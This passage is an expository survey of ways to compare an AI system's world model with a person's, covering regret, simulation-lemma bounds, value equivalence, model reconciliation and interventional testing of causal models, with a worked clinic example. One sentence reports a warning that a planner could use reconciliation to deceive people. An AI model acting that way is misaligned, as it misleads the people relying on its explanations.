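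The converse fails. A model that predicted certain recovery with the drug and none without it would have no regret when only recovery counts, but its TV from H would be 0.40 with the drug and 0.50 without it. A model's regret depends only on which action it ranks highest. If the utility function gives every outcome the same value, no model has any regret.

The same reasoning shows when two models must choose the same action. If one model's best action beats its second best by more than 2ε, the other model must prefer it too, because shifting each of the two valuations by at most ε can't close a wider gap. The test can use either model's gap. H's gap in the clinic is 0.10, so using that gap, a model would need a TV below 0.05 to guarantee agreement. But B's gap is 0.52, which exceeds its 2ε of 0.44, so B and H must agree when only recovery counts. With a treatment cost of 0.15, B's gap shrinks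 to 0.37 and agreement is no longer guaranteed; the two models do in fact disagree. A's gap grows from 0.26 to 0.41, which exceeds its 2ε of 0.36, so A and H must then agree.

*An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality* (2026) treats the gap between a model's ratings of the best and second-best actions as worth preserving in its own right. As this gap shrinks, an agent trained in the model finds it harder to learn the right choice. The paper measures this separately from the loss when the model's preferred action is wrong in the real world.

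### The sign of an effect and its size

When there are only two actions, the decision depends on whether the effect of choosing one over the other is above or below a threshold. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that researchers therefore often optimise for the wrong thing, accurate effect estimates rather than good decisions. Suppose a firm will send a customer an offer if it would raise their chance of buying by at least one percentage point. Overestimating the effect on a customer who is already above that threshold does not change the decision.

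In one example with two models of a single person, the model with the smaller error gets the sign of the effect wrong, while the other gets it right. The same is true of A and B. A's estimate of the drug's effect (−0.26) is closer than B's (+0.52) to H's +0.10, but it has the wrong sign.

Confounded records, in which treated and untreated people differ in ways that also affect the outcome, can therefore be as good a basis for decisions as a randomised experiment. The records give a biased estimate, but there are often many more of them, so the estimate varies less. In a trial of the clinic's drug with 50 patients in each group, chance alone would make the drug look worse than no drug about 16 per cent of the time, even if H is true. An analyst with a very large set of records would almost always choose correctly, even if bias halved the apparent benefit. But the bias has to leave the estimate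 on the right side of the threshold, and the raw recovery rates in the clinic's files put it on the wrong side.

Fernández-Loría and Provost also tested whether a model needs to predict effects at all. They used data on about 14 million people from Criteo, an advertising platform that had shown ads to a random 85 per cent of them. One model predicted the ad's effect on each person. The other, trained only on the 15 per cent who were not shown ads, predicted just how likely each person was to buy without the ad. When the researchers used each model to pick whom to target in held-out data, the second model did at least as well at every budget.

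That can happen when the people most likely to buy also respond most to ads, and when purchases are easier to predict than effects. It would not happen in the clinic. According to H, the drug adds ten points to the recovery rate in both blood-pressure groups, so a doctor can't predict who will benefit from knowing who is likely to recover.

### Sequences of actions

In many decision problems, each action changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. Reinforcement learning researchers model these problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy's value is the expected total reward from following it.

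The simulation lemma limits how much two models can disagree about a policy's value. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that both models predict the same rewards, and that their predictions of the next state never differ by more than δ in TV. After one step the models' distributions over states differ by at most δ, after two steps by at most 2δ, and so on. Each difference limits how far apart the expected rewards at that step can be. Adding them up over N steps gives

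difference in value ≤ δ × N(N−1)/2

The limit grows with the square of the number of steps because an early error can affect every later reward. If the models' rewards also differ by up to ε at each step, the limit rises by only about ε × N.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the classic limit is too pessimistic for long sequences. It adds another δ at every step, even after the two distributions have nothing left in common. They track the overlap between the distributions instead. At least a share 1−δ of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps it is at least (1−δ)ᵗ. With identical rewards, this gives

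difference in value ≤ N − (1 − (1−δ)ᴺ)/δ

The table shows both limits for models that differ by one percentage point per step.

| Steps | Classic limit | Lobel and Parr's limit | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 10 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 | 1,000 |

No tighter limit is possible under these assumptions. Suppose a good state gives a reward of 1 at every step, a bad state gives none, and an agent in the good state stays there forever. A model that predicts a 1 per cent chance at each step of the agent moving permanently to the bad state is wrong by exactly the amounts in the third column.

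Lobel and Parr also show that regret is at most twice the limit on the difference in value, by the same argument as for a single decision. Over 100 steps, regret could therefore be as high as 73 out of a possible 100, even if the model is never off by more than one percentage point. This is a worst case, and errors do not usually all push in the same harmful direction. But an evaluator who wants to guarantee agreement about long plans needs far more accurate predictions at each step than for a single choice.

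The guarantee also requires the models to be close in every state the agent could reach, which tests rarely establish. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a model, written as program code, whose predictions were accurate to within a billionth in every situation the acceptance test covered. Yet an agent planning with it obtained almost none of the available reward, because the code lacked a rule for situations outside the test. Planning makes such gaps more dangerous because, as *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making* points out, it steers the agent toward situations where the model is too optimistic. A low average error therefore offers little protection.

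A second version of the lemma uses the model's error on its training data and adds a penalty for how much the new policy differs from the one that produced that data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* explains that this penalty also grows with the square of the horizon, which is why some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time.

### Value equivalence

Some differences between models have no effect on decisions, such as what each predicts about the background of an image. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when two models count as the same for a given purpose. The evaluator chooses a set of policies and a set of functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. For a policy π and a function v, a model predicts the quantity

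T_π v(s) = expected immediate reward + γ × expected value of v in the next state

where s is the current state and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This calculation, called a Bellman update, is the basic step in most methods for working out how good a policy is. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same answer in every state for every chosen policy and function.

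In the clinic, suppose we compare models using two policies, "always give the drug" and "never give it", and one function, which is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. A model is then value equivalent to H if it predicts recovery rates of 0.60 with the drug and 0.50 without it, whatever it predicts about blood pressure. Adding a function that is 1 for high blood pressure rules out models that get the drug's effect on blood pressure wrong. Adding a third that is 1 for patients who recover *and* have high blood pressure leaves only models that match H's entire distribution of outcomes under each policy. Dropping the policy "never give it" would let models predict anything about untreated patients.

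Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models can only shrink as the evaluator adds policies or functions. They also show that, with S states, A actions and known rewards, an equivalent model can differ from the true one in at most S × (SA − mk) independent ways, where m is the number of independent policies and k the number of independent functions. For example, with ten states and two actions, two policies and five functions leave at most 100 ways to differ. Two policies and ten functions leave none, so only the true model remains.

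Their results also apply to combined goals, because models that are equivalent for several functions are equivalent for every weighted sum of them. An evaluator who confirms that two models predict both the same recovery rates and the same side effects doesn't need to check each way of weighing one against the other. Agreement about decisions doesn't extend in this way, as the example of H and B with a treatment cost of 0.15 shows.

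Good planning doesn't require matching every function. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) lets the evaluator choose only the policies. Two models are then equivalent if they give each chosen policy the same value, or expected discounted sum of rewards, from every starting state. Even when the set includes all policies, many models are usually equivalent to the real environment, because features that never affect the reward can behave in any way in the model. Planning with any of these models still produces a policy that is optimal in the real environment.

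The guarantee holds as long as the set includes all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Grimm and colleagues explain that if a missing policy is the only optimal one, a model may undervalue it and recommend something worse. The condition is still stricter than necessary for a single decision. B recommends the same treatment as H, but the two are not equivalent in this sense because B's recovery rates are wrong.

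Designers also use these ideas to build models. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for reaching goals using previously recorded data, treats two predicted states as equivalent if they are equally valuable for reaching the current goal, so it can treat the same two states as different when the goal changes.

### Model reconciliation

Neither regret nor value equivalence shows which of a person's beliefs led to a different decision. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) writes that the gold standard for evaluating a world model is the real-world performance of an agent trained in it, but that this measure reveals little about specific failures. Model reconciliation, a method from automated planning research, looks for the specific disagreement. Given a plan that is optimal in a machine's model but not in a person's, it searches for the smallest change to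 the person's model that would make the plan optimal there too.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block to another place, the robot plans to pick it up, tuck, move and put it down. A person who doesn't know about these restrictions expects the robot to pick up the block, move and put it down, so the tucking looks like a waste of effort. Their models differ in three places:

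- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

It is enough to tell the person that moving requires a tucked arm. The shorter plan then no longer works in the updated model, and the robot's plan becomes the best one. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation.

To find such explanations, the algorithm writes each model as a list of facts about the starting situation, the goal, and every action's cost, requirements and effects. Then it searches:

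1. Start with the person's model.
2. Generate new models by making one change at a time, always towards the machine's model.
3. Take the model with the fewest changes so far and use a planning program to check whether the machine's plan is optimal in it.
4. If so, return the changes. If not, generate further models from it and repeat step 3.

To save time, it first tries changes that involve actions in either party's plan.

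A minimal explanation can fail later. Suppose the person discovers that moving also requires a lowered torso. Since they don't know that tucking lowers it, they now expect the robot to tuck *and* crouch, and the robot's plan looks wrong again. A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this because it stays valid whatever other differences the person later discovers. For Fetch, it includes both the fact that tucking lowers the torso and the fact that moving requires a lowered torso. To find it, the algorithm searches in the other direction, starting from the machine's model and looking for the largest set of differences that can stay unexplained without ever making the plan suboptimal. The explanation consists of the remaining differences.

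Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on three standard planning problems, creating each "human" model by deleting random requirements and effects from the machine's.

| Problem type | Total differences | Minimally complete explanation | Minimally monotonic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 |
| Planetary rover | 10 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Delivering packages | 5 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |

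In the block-stacking and rover tasks, most of the differences between the models were irrelevant to the plan. But the search is slow because the number of possible sets of changes doubles with each extra difference. For one block-stacking task, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

The same idea works for the clinic, although the original method doesn't use probabilities. When only recovery counts, a doctor who uses H and a system that uses B agree, so the smallest explanation is empty even though all four recovery rates differ between H and B. With a treatment cost of 0.15, the system recommends the drug and the doctor doesn't. The system could persuade the doctor by changing one number in H, either recovery among treated patients with high blood pressure, from 0.30 to 0.66, or recovery among untreated patients with normal pressure, from 0.80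 to 0.50. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that the smallest explanation often isn't unique, and that people find some more valuable than others that are equally good in theory.

In the clinic example, if H is correct, either explanation would lead the doctor to give up a true belief and choose a worse treatment. The method always moves the person's model towards the machine's, and the search doesn't check which model is right. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person could instead dispute the explanation and get the machine's model corrected. They also warn that a planner could use the method to deceive people if it were allowed to suggest changes that contradict its own model.

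### Do people explain plans this way?

In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) ran two studies based on a search-and-rescue mission in which rubble had made the human commander's map out of date. In one study, 22 people played the robot. They saw both maps and marked changes on the commander's to show that their route was possible and the best available. Most of the 12 people given no further instructions marked every difference between the maps. When the researchers asked the other ten to use as little information as possible, most of the explanations were minimally complete.

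In the other study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were optimal. They earned 50 points for a correct judgment and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked for explanations mostly judged the routes correctly, and most participants called the explanations helpful and easy to understand. But the accuracy figures cover only people who asked, so they don't show how well the same people would have done without help. The groups were small, and the models differed only in where the rubble lay.

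The study also measured the alternative to explaining, where the robot does what the person expects. The robot's best routes cost 5.5 on average, and explaining them took 2.5 changes to the person's map. Routes that were optimal on the person's map needed no explanation but cost 16. Participants still asked for these routes to be explained about a third of the time, perhaps because working out the best route was hard even with a map they trusted.

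### What happens when goals change

Every measure in this section ignores differences that don't affect the decisions under consideration. But those differences may matter when someone has a new goal, as B's errors did once treatment had a cost.

*Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) proves that proper value equivalence no longer guarantees optimal plans when an agent cares about risk as well as the average outcome. Suppose one model predicts that an operation adds exactly five years to a patient's life, and another predicts an even chance of ten years or none. Someone who cares only about the average would make the same choices with either model, but a cautious patient would not. The paper proposes a stricter form of equivalence that covers every attitude to risk but is impractical to compute, and a practical form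 that covers only the attitudes an evaluator selects in advance.

New goals also need new policies, and a model trained to predict value may be poor at judging those. MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, learns a model that predicts rewards, values and its own choices rather than future board positions. Grimm and colleagues had shown that a simplified version of its training objective pushes the model towards proper value equivalence. For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three simpler games and compared their models' predictions with the real results. The predictions were accurate over a few steps when the agent behaved as usual. But the less likely the agent was to take a sequence of actions, the worse the model predicted that sequence's value. When the researchers removed the learned policy that guides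 MuZero's search, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the three games, although the same search worked with the true rules.

The objection is weaker when an agent pursues many goals. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) consider an agent in a maze that earns a reward for reaching one square. The value of each action depends only on how far from the goal it leaves the agent. If two squares are equally far from the goal, the values don't show which of them an action leads to. The values for a second goal, closer to one square than the other, would show which square the action leads to.

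An agent's Q-values are its estimates of the total reward that will follow each action in each state. For a given state and action, each goal gives one equation relating the Q-values to the unknown probabilities of the next states. If the environment involves chance, an evaluator generally needs as many independent goals as there are states to solve for these probabilities. If every action has only one possible result, one goal is usually enough, as long as no two states have the same value.

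In experiments on a small grid of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover an almost perfect model when the agent always moved as intended. Four goals were enough when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 were enough when the agent could also teleport. Letcher and colleagues also recovered a model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated robot arm to various positions. New policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at reaching particular speeds, a kind of goal the agent had never pursued.

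These results rely on the agent's numerical Q-values, which contain more information than its choices. In the clinic, a doctor's choices at every possible treatment cost would reveal that H predicts a benefit of 0.10 from the drug, but not the recovery rates H predicts with and without it. A model that predicted 0.90 with the drug and 0.80 without it would lead to the same choices. The two models would lead to different choices only if a new option appeared, such as a second drug known to cure 70 per cent of patients.

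An evaluator can respond to the objection in two ways. One is to state in advance which goals and policies the comparison covers, as *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making* recommends, and to claim nothing about others. The other is to return to TV, which equals the largest disagreement about an action's value that any utility function between 0 and 1 could produce. A low TV on recovery limits that disagreement for every such goal that concerns recovery alone. To limit it for goals that also involve blood pressure, the evaluator has to compare both variables together. On that comparison, A is 0.30 from H whether or not patients take the drug, which is far enough that following A's advice could lead to much worse results for some goal.

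## Choosing which interventions to test

A low TV limits regret only for the actions that the evaluator compared. To check that an AI system and a person agree wherever someone makes an important decision, an evaluator first has to write down which decisions those are. The list needs four things:

- the situations in which someone has to choose, described by what that person knows at the time
- the actions available in each situation
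- the outcomes people care about
- a weight for each situation and action, based on how often it arises and how much is at stake

The evaluator then computes the distance between the two models' predicted outcomes for each situation and action, using a measure such as total variation (TV), and reports either a weighted average of these distances or the largest one.

In the clinic, the situation is a new patient, the actions are giving and withholding the drug, and the outcome is recovery. If the evaluator compares recovery rates separately for patients with high and normal blood pressure, A passes despite disagreeing with H, because the two match within each group. The evaluator has to describe patients only by what the doctor knows before choosing, which excludes blood pressure in A because it comes after the choice.

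### Too many interventions to test them all

An evaluator has to choose which interventions to test because there are too many combinations to test them all. Ten variables already allow 5,110 ways to pair an intervention set with an outcome, and Peters and Bühlmann put the number for 20 variables at over ten million.

These counts don't include the choice of values. If every variable has two values, an experimenter can leave each one alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which gives 3^p possible experiments. There are 27 for the clinic, 59,049 for ten variables and about 3.5 billion for 20. Most real variables have more than two values.

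### Averages and worst cases

As with interventional KL, a low average can hide a serious disagreement. If two models match on 99 interventions and have a TV of 0.9 on one, the average is 0.009 but the worst case is 0.9. An average weighted by stakes falls between the two. If that one intervention matters 1,000 times as much as each of the others, the weighted average is 0.82.

The choice can also change which model looks better. Of the clinic's 27 experiments, 18 set at least one variable and leave at least one free. The table compares A and B with H on all 18, using every free variable, and then on the doctor's decision alone.

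| TV from H | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 interventions, average | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| All 18 interventions, worst case | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Drug only, effect on recovery, average | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Drug only, effect on recovery, worst case | 0.18 | 0.22 |

B has the better average over all 18 because it is exactly right about many interventions that no doctor would consider, such as setting recovery from outside. A has the better worst case because B is off by 0.36 for treated patients with high blood pressure. For the doctor's decision, A is closer both on average and in the worst case, as in the earlier comparisons of recovery, so the evaluator should also calculate regret.

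*Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) scores a model by its largest discrepancy over a declared set of interventions, with an optional penalty for each intervention's cost. Without the penalty, adding interventions to the set can raise the score but never lower it. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the evaluator also publishes the set.

### How many random tests are enough?

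Random sampling is the simplest way to test a long list. Suppose a test fails when the two models recommend different actions. If this happened in 1 of every 1,000 decisions, n random tests would all pass with probability 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 2,995. After about 3,000 tests without a failure, the evaluator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the models recommend different actions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions.

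Drug safety specialists use the same arithmetic. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls it the rule of three: if none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99 per cent, the evaluator needs about 4,600 tests. Khanzadeh and colleagues used 20 random interventions to check each certificate in their audit of image classifiers. At 95 per cent confidence, 20 passes would rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent.

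The guarantee applies only to decisions drawn the same way as the tests. A situation that arises once in 10,000 decisions has a 74 per cent chance of never appearing in 3,000 random tests. If that situation is an emergency, the evaluator should draw tests in proportion to their stakes instead of their frequency. Passing all 3,000 tests then shows that failures account for less than a thousandth of the total stakes.

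### Covering every intervention with a few tests

Random sampling doesn't use the structure of causal models. A variable's mechanism stays the same when an experimenter intervenes on other variables, so one test can provide information about many interventions. *Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions* (Acharya, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2018) uses this property to test two models against every possible intervention.

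Acharya and colleagues call two models ε-far if their distributions differ by more than ε in total variation distance after at least one intervention, which may set any variables to any values. The task is to tell identical models from ε-far ones. For two unknown models on the same known graph with n variables, they prove that at most a constant times log n interventions are enough. Each intervention requires roughly n/ε² samples from each model. The test is right with probability at least two thirds, and repeating it makes the answer more reliable.

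The theorem assumes a limit on how many parents a variable can have and a limit on confounding. Hidden common causes tie some variables together into groups, and these groups must be small. Without hidden causes, every group is a single variable and the test works like this:

1. Let d be the largest number of parents of any variable. For each intervention, leave each variable alone with probability 1/(d+1), and otherwise set it to a random value.
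2. Generate enough interventions that, for every variable and every combination of its parents' values, at least one intervention sets the parents to that combination and leaves the variable alone.
3. Carry out each intervention in both models and collect samples.
4. Use the samples to compare the two models' distributions for each variable under each combination of its parents' values. If any comparison finds a difference, declare the models different.

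Acharya and colleagues call the set in step 2 a covering set. Seven experiments are enough for H's graph. One is observing without intervening, which tests the mechanism for blood pressure. Two set blood pressure alone to each of its two values, which tests the mechanism for prescribing. The last four set both blood pressure and the drug to each of their four combinations, which tests the mechanism for recovery and would show that B's recovery rates are wrong.

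The number of interventions needed grows slowly with the number of variables because each intervention tests many mechanisms at once. If each variable has two values and at most two parents, a random intervention leaves a given variable alone and sets its parents to a given combination of values with probability at least 1/27. Ten variables give at most 40 such cases, and about 220 random interventions cover them all with 99 per cent probability. A thousand variables give 100 times as many cases, but about 340 interventions are enough, since each extra intervention reduces the chance of missing any given case by the same factor.

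Models that agree on the mechanisms agree about every intervention, because the distribution after an intervention is a product of the mechanisms it leaves intact. Acharya and colleagues measure differences by squared Hellinger distance, 1 − Σ √(P(o)Q(o)), summed over the outcomes o. If every local difference is at most γ, the differences add up to at most a constant times nγ after any intervention. The test therefore has to detect local differences of about ε²/n, which takes about n/ε² samples.

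### Why fewer tests would not do

Acharya and colleagues also prove that some graphs require a number of interventions proportional to log n, even if the evaluator has unlimited samples and chooses each intervention after seeing the earlier results. To prove this, they construct pairs of models that agree on every intervention the evaluator tried but disagree completely on one the evaluator didn't try.

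In a simple example, a variable has ten parents, each with two values. In both models, the variable is a coin flip for 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations of its parents' values. For the last combination, it is always 0 in one model and always 1 in the other. An evaluator who tests only the first 1,023 combinations finds no difference between the models, but the total variation distance (TV) between their predictions for the last combination is 1.

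Such models are contrived, and typical cases may be easier. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) cites a 2019 result on a related task, recovering an unknown graph through interventions. According to that result, the average number of interventions needed for a standard kind of random graph does not grow with the number of variables.

### What the theorem would require of an AI system and a person

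The theorem assumes that both models have the same graph. Acharya and colleagues prove a version for an unknown graph, but the models must still share it. Each model may leave out some of the graph's arrows, as long as the two models' arrows together form no cycle. H and A fail this condition because they have opposite arrows. The seven experiments for H's graph would still show that A is wrong, since it predicts the wrong prescribing rate when someone sets blood pressure. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this for other such pairs.

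The limits on parents and confounding may not hold either, and the upper bound grows exponentially with both. With binary variables, up to five parents each and confounded groups of three, the upper bound is about 110 million times log n. Without a limit on parents, even comparing two models' observational distributions can take a number of samples proportional to 2^(n/2), as *Entropy Equivalence Testing* (2026) notes.

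The most serious problem is that the test checks whether two models are identical. It may reject models that differ by a trivial amount, and a person's model and an AI system's will always differ by at least that much. An evaluator needs a test that rejects models only when the differences are large.

*Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for estimating the TV between two models' interventional distributions to within ε when the intervention is on a single variable. The models can have different graphs, and the only data it needs are observational samples from each. For H and A, it would estimate a TV of about 0.30 when everyone gets the drug. But the evaluator must know both graphs, the graphs must allow the effect to be calculated from observational data, and the relevant combinations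 of values must not be too rare in those data. *Efficient inference of interventional distributions* (2021) extends this kind of learning from observational data to interventions on several variables at once.

### Scoring only the chosen treatments and outcomes

Acharya and colleagues consider every intervention because they assume no prior information about which ones are relevant. An evaluator who has listed the decisions that matter has that information. They can restrict SID to chosen pairs of variables, or give chosen interventions more weight in Peyrard and West's interventional distance. *SNAP* (Schubert, Claassen and Magliacane, 2025) defines a targeted intervention distance that measures errors in the size of effects. This distance is the absolute difference between the estimated and true effects, averaged over all ordered pairs of target variables. If the estimated graph leaves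 an effect undetermined, the distance also averages over the possible values of that effect.

With the drug and recovery as the targets and H as the truth, A's prediction of the drug's effect on recovery is off by 0.36 and B's is off by 0.42. Both correctly predict that recovery has no effect on the drug, so the distances are 0.18 for A and 0.21 for B.

Schubert and colleagues found that making an estimated graph more accurate overall often does not make it more accurate about the effects of interest. They tested discovery algorithms on simulated data, with four randomly chosen targets. More data reduced the structural Hamming distance (SHD) between the estimated and true graphs but barely changed the targeted distance. Their own method often had a worse SHD than the other methods but about the same targeted distance.

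That method saves work by dropping variables that cannot be direct or indirect causes of any target. In simulated networks of 300 variables, an average of about 34 were either one of the four targets or a possible cause of one. On a published network of 66 variables, dropping variables this way before running the PC algorithm cut the number of statistical tests it needed from about 12,800 to 955. An evaluator comparing two world models could shorten the list of interventions in the same way. But if the evaluator forgot to include a side effect as a target, the method would drop it unless it was a possible cause of one of the listed targets.

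*ACTIVA* (2025), which introduces a method for predicting the effects of interventions, reports separate scores for variables that an action can affect and variables that it can't. Separate scores would help catch A's mistake, because in H the drug can't affect blood pressure.

### Looking for the largest disagreement

An evaluator can search for interventions on which the models disagree instead of sampling them. Statisticians have long designed experiments to separate rival theories, as in a 1967 paper by Box and Hill that Khanzadeh and colleagues cite. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) gives an example with four candidate graphs. If an experimenter sets both X and Y, each graph predicts a different result for Z, so one experiment identifies the right graph. Setting Y alone eliminates only two of the four.

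The choice of what to measure also affects how many patients a trial needs. If H is true, a trial of the clinic's drug needs an average of about 46 treated patients to favour H over A by 20 to 1 when the evaluator records only recovery, but about 14 when the evaluator records blood pressure. Recording recovery as well as blood pressure adds no evidence for either model, because H and A give the same probability of recovery once blood pressure is known.

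With more than two candidates, Eslami eliminates models one experiment at a time, as Khanzadeh and colleagues do, but always chooses the intervention that produces the largest disagreement between any two remaining candidates. Eslami tested this method on a chain of four variables, with eight possible ways of directing the three links. It found the right one in 1.50 rounds on average, compared with 2.24 when interventions were chosen at random. The advantage depends on finding interventions that split the candidates into sizeable groups. If each intervention rules out only one candidate, the method has to eliminate them almost one by one.

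The evaluator also has to choose what value to set a variable to. *Interventions, Where and How?* (2022) selects both the variable and its value by estimating how much each experiment would reveal about the causal model. Eslami works through an example with two variables, X and Y, that each have a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.6. If X causes Y, setting X to *a* shifts the average of Y by 0.6*a*, but if Y causes X, the average of Y doesn't change. Larger values of *a* therefore make the two models easier to tell apart. If a penalty of 0.2*a*² is subtracted from the shift to discourage large interventions, the best value is *a* = 1.5.

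These methods try to identify the whole model, which may be unnecessary. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) instead chooses experiments to help answer a particular causal question, and plans several experiments ahead. For the clinic's doctor, the question would be how the drug affects recovery.

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether any intervention below a given cost separates two models is NP-complete, so in the worst case the search for one can become impractical as the number of variables grows. The search stays manageable if each intervention sets only a few variables. In their audit, choosing the lowest-cost intervention on which candidates disagreed led to a certificate at an average total cost of 4.0, compared with 33.9 for random interventions.

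However, such a search can't find a mistake that all the candidates share, such as their reliance on the internal unit that some networks bypassed. In one test of those networks, the search ended with an invalid certificate in 97 per cent of runs, while random interventions exposed the mistake in 97 per cent. An evaluator should therefore keep some random tests even when a targeted search is much more efficient.

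### Actions that nobody has tried

When two world models disagree about a common action, an evaluator can settle the disagreement with a trial or past records. But some of the decisions that matter most involve actions that are rare, dangerous or new, such as giving patients ten times the usual dose. Eslami insists that experimenters decide which interventions are permissible before searching for the most revealing one, which may otherwise be harmful or impossible. If an action is untried and should not be tested, the evaluator can only compare the models' predictions.

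Such a comparison is still useful. If an AI system predicts that a tenfold dose is safe and a doctor predicts that it is fatal, at least one of them is wrong, and the doctor has good reason not to let the system choose the dose. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both may have extrapolated from the same records in the same mistaken way.

The evaluator should also leave out the penalty that Eslami's score allows for dangerous interventions, because comparing predictions harms nobody. The penalty is sensible when choosing experiments to carry out, but in a score for agreement it would hide the disagreements that matter most. For example, a TV of 0.9 with a penalty of 1 would count as −0.1, which is less than the 0 that two models get for agreeing about what happens when nobody intervenes.

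Data on safe actions can sometimes help predict the results of an untried one. If each mechanism works the same way regardless of what happens elsewhere, an evaluator can test the mechanisms separately and combine the results, as Acharya and colleagues do, without trying the whole combination. But, as with interventional KL, the data must cover the conditions that the new action would create. If the clinic had never given the drug to anyone with normal blood pressure, H's figure of 90 per cent recovery for those patients would be a guess. The certificates from Khanzadeh and colleagues are limited in a similar way, because models that passed can still make entirely different predictions beyond the chosen cost.

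## Matching the variables of two different models

Every measure so far assumes that the two models share the same variables, but a doctor's model and an AI system's probably won't. The doctor might think in terms of "high blood pressure", while the system stores an exact reading, or a mixture of age, kidney function and heart rate that nobody has named. Someone has to specify what the doctor's variables and actions correspond to in the system's model before an evaluator can check whether the two models agree about an intervention.

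### Abstraction maps

An abstraction map translates the states and interventions of a detailed model into those of a coarser one. It consists of a function τ for states and a function ω for interventions. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, call the coarse model an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

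τ(detailed outcome of i) = coarse outcome of ω(i)

where both outcomes are probability distributions. Intervening and then translating has to give the same answer as translating and then intervening. The function ω must also preserve the order of interventions: if one intervention extends another by setting more variables, its translation can't contradict the other's. Without this rule, leaving the detailed model alone could count as an intervention in the coarse one.

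Suppose an AI system's model of the clinic distinguishes three blood-pressure readings, and τ maps the upper two to "high". In this model, as in H, doctors give the drug to 20 per cent of patients with normal pressure and 80 per cent of the rest.

| Reading | Share of patients | Recovery without the drug | Recovery with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
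| 180 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

If everyone takes the drug, the system predicts a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.60. If no one takes it, the system predicts 0.50. Both predictions match H, so H is an exact transformation of the system's model as long as people intervene only on the drug. H no longer matches once people can also set blood pressure. The system predicts that 38 per cent of patients would recover at a reading of 150 and 18 per cent at 180, while H predicts 28 per cent for every "high" reading. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that exactness depends on which interventions are allowed, and note that their own examples would stop being exact if they allowed more.

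The match also depends on the mix of patients. At a clinic where every patient with high pressure has a reading of 180, the system would predict a recovery rate of 0.55 with the drug, but H's numbers would still give 0.60.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that exact transformations can connect models that differ in important ways. A well-chosen probability distribution can hide a difference. So can a well-chosen ω, because ω doesn't have to depend on τ. They derive ω from τ instead. An intervention on the detailed model then has a translation only if τ maps the states it leaves possible to exactly the states that some intervention on the coarse model leaves possible. In their voting example, 99 people form three groups of 33, and the coarse model records only each group's total. Setting one person's vote to yes leaves the group's total anywhere from 1 to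 33. No intervention on the total leaves exactly that range, so setting a single vote has no translation.

Beckers and Halpern expect *constructive abstraction* to be the most useful version. It sorts the detailed variables into separate clusters, one for each coarse variable, and ignores any that are left over. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that these clusters show where the detailed model represents each coarse variable, while an exact match under interventions doesn't.

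### Ambiguous interventions

Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing several variables with their sum if combinations with the same sum can have different outcomes. The standard example is total cholesterol, which the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discussed in 2004. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but experiments that changed it through diet gave contradictory results. Rubenstein and colleagues explain that the total combines LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk, with HDL cholesterol, which lowers it. Different diets can therefore change the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart.

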